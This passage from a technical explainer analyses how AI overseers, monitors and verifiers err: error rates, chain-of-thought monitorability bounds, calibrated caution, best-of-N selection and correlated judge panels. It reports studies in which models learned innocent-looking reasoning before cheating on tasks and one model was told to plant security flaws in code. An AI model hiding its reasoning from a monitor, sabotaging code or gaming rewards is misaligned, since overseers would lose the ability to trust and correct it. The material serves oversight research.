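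Part of such a loss is avoidable if the correct rates would have led to a different decision. Suppose a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, and an engineer who believes that one action in a thousand is harmful blocks on every alarm. If the real figure is one in 10,000, blocking is worthwhile only if a miss is at least as bad as 1,111 false alarms. The engineer's policy then does as much harm as 105,000 false alarms per million actions, while ignoring the overseer would do as much as 50,000.

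A rough estimate of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm is often good enough, unless it is wrong by a large factor. Near a break-even point, a wrong estimate does little damage. An engineer who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms would use only auto mode's first stage. If a miss is really as bad as 600 false alarms, that choice raises the loss by 17% compared with the full system. If it is really as bad as 50, the loss is seven times the full system's.

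### Adding noise to a signal

If a fault reverses a random tenth of the example overseer's verdicts, its TPR falls to 0.82 and its FPR rises to 0.18. Blocking the actions it flags is then worthwhile only when a miss is between 219 and 4,551 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of between 111 and 8,991 times. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the loss over the million actions rises from the equivalent of 200,000 false alarms to 360,000.

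Random noise like this can never help someone who uses the verdicts optimally. A person with the original verdicts could reverse a random tenth of them and get the same results as the faulty overseer. The best policy with the original verdicts is therefore at least as good as the best policy with the faulty ones, whatever the base rate and the consequences of each decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, also proved the converse for a true state with two possible values, such as harmful or harmless. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is equivalent to a noisy version of the first.

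Many pairs of overseers can't be ranked this way. For yes/no verdicts, Blackwell's condition is that the better overseer's alarms are at least as likely to be right and its unflagged actions are at least as likely to be harmless. In the million actions, 17% of alarms are right at auto mode's error rates, compared with 0.9% for the example overseer. But about 1.7 in 10,000 unflagged actions are harmful at auto mode's rates, compared with 1.1 in 10,000 for the example overseer. Auto mode's rates are better if a miss is less than 1,370 times as bad as a false alarm, and the example overseer is better if it is more than that.

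The theorem does not hold for someone who uses the verdicts badly. If a miss costs only 50 times as much as a false alarm, an engineer who blocks on every alarm from the example overseer would save money if the alarms stopped completely.

### Bounding the gap to an ideal monitor

The expected-loss formula works only if the error rates are known. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds how much worse a monitor can be than an ideal one. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its output, and predicts whether the output will have some property, such as code that cheats on its tests. The ideal monitor knows the exact probability of each output given that reasoning, and can tell whether each output has the property. It can still be wrong, because the reasoning may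 not determine the output.

The bound is

gap in accuracy ≤ √(2 × misspecification error)

The misspecification error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two monitors' probabilities, a measure that is zero when they are identical. An error of 0.005 guarantees that the real monitor's accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the ideal. The misspecification error is in turn no larger than the sum of two parts:

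- The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. It is large if the model reasons in a private code.
- The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it knew what the output was. A monitor that accepts a clever excuse for cheating has this problem.

The information gap and elicitation error have different remedies. Training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs can reduce the information gap, while a more capable monitor or more computing time per case can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning. Using a copy of the model to predict its own outputs removes the information gap, but those predictions may be untrustworthy if the model hides its reasoning on purpose.

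The bound on the accuracy gap can be very loose. Suppose the ideal monitor gives a 10% chance of cheating in every case and the real one gives 1%. Both always predict "no cheating", so they are equally accurate, but the bound allows a gap of 54 percentage points. The bound also guarantees little when harm is rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, ruling out a monitor that never raises an alarm requires a bound below 0.1 percentage points, and therefore a misspecification error below 0.0000005.

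A monitor's accuracy can also change as the model it watches learns. Anwar and colleagues trained small models on tasks they could cheat on. In the maths and theorem-writing tasks, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning before cheating, even though the training did not penalise them for being caught, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. An extra reward for reasoning that helps predict the output largely prevented this.

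### Bounding the rate of harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, bound the average harm directly and do not need to know the overseers' error rates. Their method adjusts how cautious the system is according to what happened after earlier actions:

1. An agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
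2. Several overseers score each action. Its penalty is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, between those scores and the same overseers' scores for the fallback.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.
4. Once the harm is known, the system changes λ by step size × (harm − target).

If harm is scored as 0 or 1 and the target is 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Averaged over all actions so far,

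average harm ≤ target + ((safe λ − starting λ) / step size + 1) / number of actions

The safe λ is a value high enough that the system always chooses the fallback. If the safe λ is 3, the starting value is 0 and the step size is 0.1, the last term is 31 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.3 points after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

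A perturbation lemma shows how the overseers' errors affect the method. If their scores for any action are off by at most σ in total, the penalty is off by at most 2σ, because it compares the scores of two actions. To rule out every harmful action, λ then has to be at most

largest gain in usefulness / (smallest error-free penalty on a harmful action − 2σ)

If the gain and the penalty are both 1, a λ of 1 is enough for perfect overseers. With a σ of 0.2, the system may need a λ of 1.67, so it will reject more of the useful actions. Once σ reaches 0.5, the lemma no longer guarantees that any λ is enough, because the errors could hide a harmful action completely.

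The value of σ doesn't change the long-run target, as long as some λ is safe and the system learns which actions did harm. Errors in that feedback matter more. If they average zero, their effect fades over time, but a consistent bias can permanently raise the average harm by up to the size of the bias. Suppose the example overseer supplied the feedback. It would report 10% of actions as harmful even if the agent always chose the fallback, so a target of 5% would raise λ until the agent chose only the fallback. A target of 14% would hold the true rate of harm at about 5%.

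Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough fix, with secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of the thorough ones. The quick fix was the fallback. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored the fixes. Each copy saw only four other files from the project.

| Policy | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
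|---|---|---|
| Always the quick fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. Without any overseer, using the thorough fix on a random 9% of problems and the quick fix on the rest would also give a flaw rate of 5% and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. Most of the safety came from learning afterwards which fixes contained flaws and becoming more cautious. This helped when the share of sabotaged thorough fixes jumped from 20% to 80%. The method held the flaw rate at 6.1%, against a target of 5%, while the rate rose to 18.2% under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

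In a text-based game, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% of actions to 10.9%, against a target of 10%, while the agent's average reward fell only from 54.0 to 49.0. But another language model decided what counted as a violation, so the error in these rates is unknown.

The method also reacts only after harm has been observed. Overman and Bayati warn that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because a low average rate of harm is not enough if a single harmful action is a disaster.

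## Choosing the best output by a noisy score

A developer can often get a better answer from a model by having it write several and keeping the one that an overseer scores highest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. A candidate is more likely to be chosen if the overseer overrates it. In this setting, a positive is a correct answer.

### Why the winner is overrated

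Suppose three answers are equally good, and a judge's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 mark. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 marks too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that when people pick the option with the highest unbiased estimate, it turns out worse than estimated on average.

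The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are one mark apart, the judge picks the best answer 73% of the time, and the winning score is too high by 0.54 marks. If they are three marks apart, the judge picks the best answer 98% of the time, and the winning score is too high by 0.07 marks. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the paper, whose original figure for the one-mark gap was less than half the correct value because of a simulation error.

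If true quality and error are both normally distributed, the earlier formula for the best guess at the truth also applies to the winner. With all values measured from the candidates' average, it becomes

expected true value of the winner = reliability ratio × its score

The best of N scores is on average k standard deviations above the mean, where k depends only on N. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The standard deviation of the scores is that of the true values divided by the square root of the reliability ratio, so

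expected true value of the winner = √(reliability ratio) × k × standard deviation of true values

Choosing by perfect scores would give a gain of k × the standard deviation of the true values. Choosing by noisy scores therefore achieves a fraction of that gain equal to the square root of the reliability ratio, which is 89% for a ratio of 0.8, 71% for 0.5 and 45% for 0.2. The table shows a judge with a ratio of 0.8, where the standard deviation is 2 marks for the true values and 1 mark for the judge's errors. All figures are in marks above the average candidate.

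| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner gets better, but its score also overstates its quality by more. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which here means replacing each score with the best guess of the candidate's true quality. This changes how good the developer should expect the winner to be, but it can change which candidate wins only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if the average is 6, a score of 9 with a reliability ratio of 0.5 becomes 7.5, while a score of 8.5 with a ratio of 0.9 becomes 8.25, so the candidate with the lower original score wins.

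In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the formula on Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of questions. The error comes from having few questions rather than from misjudged answers, but the arithmetic is the same. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's apparent lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the model and task. Across all set sizes, the formula's predictions of that share were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

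Keeping only the rewrites that seem better adds to the exaggeration. Suppose a rewrite is one standard error worse than the current version. Its measured gain is correct on average over all tests, but averages 1.5 standard errors too high when the program accepts the rewrite. After the first round, at most 39% of the rewrites in any setting were real improvements. By the end of a run, the score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

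### The precision ceiling

Many verifiers only accept or reject. Suppose a developer generates N candidates, submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, and submits nothing if it rejects them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a correct answer. If the candidates are independent, the calculation has three steps:

1. The verifier accepts a share of all candidates equal to TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).
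2. The chance that it accepts at least one of N is 1 − (1 − share accepted)^N.
3. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates is like checking them in random order and taking the first one accepted. That candidate is correct with a probability equal to the verifier's precision, however many others it accepted.

Multiplying the last two gives

success = precision × (1 − (1 − share accepted)^N)

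If 20% of candidates are correct, the example overseer accepts 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26% of them, and its precision is 18 / 26, or 69%. The chance of selecting a correct candidate is 18% with one candidate, 48% with four and 69% with sixteen. More candidates can't raise it above 69%, because by then the overseer has almost certainly accepted one, and 31% of those it accepts are wrong.

The table compares verifiers at the same base rate. It includes the rule-based maths checker and Zhu's judge described earlier, which have almost the same J.

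| Verifier | TPR | FPR | 1 candidate | 4 | 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| Example overseer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% | 48% | 69% | 69% |
| Example overseer, made stricter | 0.60 | 0.01 | 12% | 40% | 83% | 94% |
| Rule-based maths checker | 0.896 | 0 | 18% | 55% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.999 | 0.104 | 20% | 52% | 70% | 71% |

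A miss costs little when there are plenty of candidates, because another correct one will come along, but a false positive ends the search with a wrong answer. The stricter overseer has a J of only 0.59 and still does better than the standard one with sixteen candidates. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the loss from resampling until the verifier accepts in terms of J. Their result rearranges to

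ceiling = base rate + J × base rate × (1 − base rate) / share accepted

Of two verifiers with the same J, the one that accepts fewer candidates therefore has the higher ceiling.

The ceiling is lower still when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose 40% of the model's candidates are right on half of the tasks and none are right on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 20%, but the success rate with sixteen candidates is 43% instead of 69%, because any answer the verifier accepts on the impossible tasks is wrong.

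*The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives in programming tests cap the accuracy of resampling, and that the best number of attempts is often small. This can happen when tasks vary in difficulty and wrong answers do harm. With 100 tasks like those above, the first candidate produces 18 correct submissions and 8 wrong ones. By the tenth candidate, nearly all the unfinished tasks are impossible, so that candidate adds 0.1 correct submissions and 2 wrong ones.

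### Selection on real tasks

Iyengar tested the formula on public data from maths, science questions, programming and software engineering agents, with up to 10,000 attempts per task. Differences in difficulty mattered a lot. Llama 3 8B solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct on 96% of problems, but it was actually 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, at least one was correct on 98% of problems, but choosing the most common answer still got only about 43% right.

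The best verifier threshold depended on the number of attempts, as the formula implies. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an agent resolved 32.5% with a single attempt. Submitting only the attempts that an LLM verifier scored at 0.5 or higher lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second try. It was best to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

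Iyengar therefore recommends measuring accuracy and error rates on a small labelled sample and using the formula to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. In most tests, the sample was 32 attempts per task on half the tasks. On the other half, the best version of this method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always asking nine judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

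The sample has to come from the model that will do the work. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted more wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Developers can't adjust pass/fail tests this way.

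### How the top scores set the limit

If the verifier gives scores, the developer can submit the candidate with the highest one. Iyengar found that this can work much better or somewhat worse than relying on verdicts. On a set of maths problems, the candidate with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when using judges' verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring candidate was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

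Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for any one question, the result depends only on the model's accuracy and the verifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the origin, where the threshold is so high that the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the verifier accepts everything.

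The limit follows from the formula for precision. Raising the threshold moves the verifier towards the origin, where the ratio of TPR to FPR becomes the slope of the curve. Accuracy with unlimited candidates is therefore

limit = slope × base rate / (slope × base rate + 1 − base rate)

At a base rate of 20%, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 69%, the same as the example overseer's ceiling, and a slope of 36 gives 90%. A slope of 1 gives 20%, no better than choosing a candidate at random, because the highest scores are as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If some threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

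For a limited number of candidates, accuracy depends on the whole curve. Best-of-N fails if a wrong candidate wins. Each candidate is wrong with probability 1 − base rate, and it wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. This gives

accuracy = 1 − N × (1 − base rate) × average of (1 − share accepted)^(N − 1)

The average is over thresholds spaced evenly by FPR from 0 to 1. With two candidates the formula becomes simple:

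gain from a second candidate = base rate × (1 − base rate) × (2 × ranking accuracy − 1)

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which equals the area under the ROC curve. It determines the gain from a second candidate, while the curve's slope at the origin determines the limit as the number of candidates grows. Neither determines the other, so results with few candidates don't predict results with many.

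Suppose a verifier ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, except that one in every 1,000 wrong answers gets the highest score. Its ranking accuracy is 99.9%. If 20% of candidates are correct, it picks a correct answer 96% of the time from 16 candidates, 45% of the time from 1,000 and almost never from 10,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a flaw in the top fraction of the scores changes accuracy by at most that fraction times the number of candidates. Here the fraction is 0.08%, so the flaw could change accuracy by at most 1.3 points in a test with 16 candidates.

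Suppose the accuracy of the chosen output approaches a limit below 100% as the number of candidates, N, grows. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many candidates have been tested, a different verifier could match the results so far arbitrarily closely and still end at 0% as N increases, while another could match them and end at 100%. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, accuracy never falls as N grows, so it cannot collapse to 0%, but it may still stop improving at any point.

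Qwen3 verifiers of different sizes gave nearly identical results on one school maths question with up to three candidates, and clearly different results with more. Across the whole GSM8K test of such questions, the 4B and 32B verifiers also performed equally well with few candidates but differed with more. Dorner and colleagues also compared best-of-N with generating answers until one passes a threshold. If higher scores always mean a higher chance of being correct, the threshold method is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, and the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as that number grows.

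### When more candidates make the choice worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the name overoptimisation to a decline in true quality as the score keeps rising. When they optimised outputs against small reward models, true quality rose to a peak and then fell. Later work has tried to explain when this happens.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, the best of n is roughly

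average + standard deviation × √(2 × ln n)

With few candidates, the group with the higher average score usually wins. With many, the standard deviation matters more, so wrong answers eventually win if their scores vary more. The two groups' best scores are level at about

n = exp(difference in averages² / (2 × difference in standard deviations²))

Suppose that, on average, correct answers score 2 and wrong answers score 0, and that the correct answers' standard deviation is 1. The crossover is at about 3,000 candidates if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, and at about 7 if it is 2. The formula gives only a rough scale, and accuracy may peak at a different number of candidates.

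Real reward models decline less often than this might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five public benchmarks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three other models did worse than random choice even with two candidates. For instance, choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 points less accurate than choosing one at random.

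A developer with labelled answers can find the number of candidates at which accuracy peaks and stop there. Gui and colleagues chose this limit on half the data and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the combinations that needed a limit about as well as a check of the top scores did. Neither check can rule out a decline beyond 32 candidates.

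### Heavy-tailed error

Whether a very high score is good evidence of quality depends on how often the overseer makes very large errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose half of all answers have a true value of +1 and half have −1, and the score is the true value plus an independent error. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score has a true value of +1.

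| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 (tail falls exponentially) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 90% | 69% | 52% |

A score of 100 requires an error of 99 on a good answer or 101 on a bad one. Under the normal distribution, an error of 101 is vastly less likely than 99, so the answer is almost certainly good. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is almost no evidence that the answer is good. Gui and colleagues proved that these three patterns hold generally when true value has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the maximum, levels off, or falls back to the average.

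Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study true values with no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the kept outputs grows without limit if the error is independent of true value and has a tail lighter than exponential. It falls back to that of an average output if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value.

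They prove a related result for training. Developers often train a model to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the original ones, and β sets the size of the penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to outputs that the overseer can score reliably. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves like the original nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

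For example, suppose the original model's average score is zero and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Changing the model so that 1% of outputs score above 1,000 raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. Changing it so that one output in 100,000 scores above a million also raises the average by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), both changes would require a divergence of about 10. In the two low-divergence cases, the average true value hardly changes, provided that true value is light-tailed, because almost all outputs are the same as before.

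The result reverses if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. In that case, as β approaches zero, the true value of the best model under this objective grows without limit. The bad result also shows only what is possible. Kwa and colleagues point out that training may not find the low-divergence models and more often increases score and divergence together.

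Best-of-N is less exposed to this failure because it can only choose among outputs that the original model produced. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected top score grows no faster than a power of log N. Best-of-N therefore can't produce an enormous average score from a tiny change in the model.

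Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random text were harder to classify. A search for text with extreme scores found a text that scored only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and the Llama model would almost never write it. Using that text in 1% of outputs would raise the average score by 0.02 at a divergence of 13. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently.

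The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors tend to have low true value, though they can't exclude heavy-tailed errors in the reward models OpenAI used.

Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can remove most of the benefit of selecting by score. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer makes normal errors with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. An output that scores 10 is far more likely to be an ordinary one with a large error than a true 10. As selection gets stricter, expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because among outputs scored with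 error, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops helping, even though neither the true values nor the errors have heavy tails.

Gui and colleagues show that selecting by score can do worse than choosing at random if the normally distributed error is largest for the worst outputs. In one of their simulations, true value fell as N grew even though the score ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption, and gives an example in which the expected true value at any given large error is lower when the error's tail is lighter.

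Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents the training failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it can introduce a new error when the true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with profits from share trading. An agent whose reward has a fixed minimum has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

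## Combining several overseers

A company that runs one overseer on every action could run three and combine their verdicts. The gain depends on the voting rule and on how often the overseers make the same mistakes.

### Voting rules

Suppose three copies of the example overseer err independently, and the system flags an action when at least two of them do. All three catch a harmful action with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two catch it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority has a TPR of 0.972. The same calculation gives an FPR of 0.028. With a majority of five copies, the rates would be 0.991 and 0.009. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

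The system could instead flag an action when any overseer does, or only when all of them do.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | J | Precision if one action in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.9% |
| Any of three flags | 0.999 | 0.271 | 0.73 | 0.4% |
| At least two of three flag | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.94 | 3.4% |
| All three flag | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 42% |

The majority rule has the highest J, but the best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 1,000 of a million actions are harmful, the majority rule catches 243 more of them than requiring all three flags does, and raises 26,973 more false alarms, or 111 per extra catch. Acting on any single flag catches another 27 and raises another 242,757 false alarms, or 8,991 per extra catch. The majority rule is therefore best when a miss is between 111 and 8,991 times as bad as a false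 alarm. Below that range it is better to require all three flags, and above it to act on any flag.

Auto mode's two stages work like a unanimous rule, since the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Requiring unanimous acceptance can also suit a verifier that chooses among many candidate answers, because accepting a wrong answer then does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

### What shared errors do to a vote

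If overseers tend to misread the same cases, extra votes add less information. When n overseers have equal error rates and every pair's errors have the same correlation, the variance of their average error is

variance of one error × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n

Independent overseers would reach the same variance with a smaller number of votes, called the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

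Eight judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent judges (8 / 4.5). Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 2 (1 / 0.5). The correlation has to be calculated from the judges' errors rather than their verdicts, because even perfect judges' verdicts agree.

Groups with the same effective number of overseers can differ in how often the majority is wrong. The table compares independent copies of the example overseer with two sets of dependent copies, both with an error correlation of 0.5. In the first set, all the copies give the same verdict on a random half of the cases and err independently on the rest. In the second, 18% of cases are hard, and each copy misreads a hard case 55% of the time but never misreads an easy one.

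| Number of copies | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, same verdict on half the cases | Majority wrong, some hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| Very many | 0% | 5% | 18% |

On a hard case, most copies are usually wrong, so a larger vote makes the wrong verdict more certain.

Shared errors do even more damage to a unanimous rule. If three copies give the same verdict on half the cases, the rule's false positive rate rises from 0.001 to 0.05. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, the rule's precision falls from 42% to 1.6%.

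### How often real judges err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a user would need gold labels to know which member was best.

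Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. That panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual judge.

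More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on public benchmarks. Two models with no known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

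Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that chose the better of two responses. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges and reward models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
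| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five weak judges to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges and slightly raised the majority's accuracy. The three most accurate judges were more accurate still, even though their effective number was the lowest. On a second data set, about the safety of responses, the panel of eleven was the most accurate.

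Wrong gold labels can make accurate judges look more correlated than they are, because each wrong label makes nearly all of them appear wrong on the same case. Suppose judges err independently on 4% of cases and 4% of the gold labels are wrong. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.46. Label errors could therefore explain part of the high correlation between frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation in a panel of small models, but those models make so many errors that wrong labels matter much less.

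Treating correlated votes as separate evidence also makes an evaluator overconfident. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses from one RewardBench category and tested whether ten judges favoured the better responses. The result was statistically significant in 79% of draws when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

### When more votes lower precision

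For a verifier, where a positive is a correct answer, Iyengar derives the exact condition under which a majority of several calls has lower precision than a single call:

FPR of the majority / FPR of one call > TPR of the majority / TPR of one call

Extra votes therefore lower precision if they increase the ratio of the FPR to the TPR. In the example with hard cases, a very large vote raises the FPR from 0.10 to 0.18 and lowers the TPR from 0.90 to 0.82, so precision falls. A rise in the FPR does not always lower precision, because the TPR may rise by a larger factor.

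Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama 3.1 70B and verdicts from eight LLM judges, with each call going to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the FPR from 0.507 to 0.534 (a factor of 1.05) and the TPR from 0.931 to 0.955 (a factor of 1.03). Using nine calls instead of one lowered the highest achievable precision on 61% of the problems, though its average over all problems hardly changed. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't reject an answer that most judges accept.

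On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls multiplied the false positive rate by 0.75 and the true positive rate by 1.07. The highest achievable precision rose from 57% to 64% on average. The share of questions with a correct final answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

Those gains don't account for the share of the budget that the extra calls use. When each call used as much of the budget as writing another candidate answer, always using nine calls on GPQA did 3.8 points worse than the best division of the budget, and always using one did 2.6 points worse. On MATH-500, always using one call was within 0.1 points of the best division.

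### Fourteen judges with the same bias

Voting can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but also over 75% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote accepted 81% of the invalid feedback.

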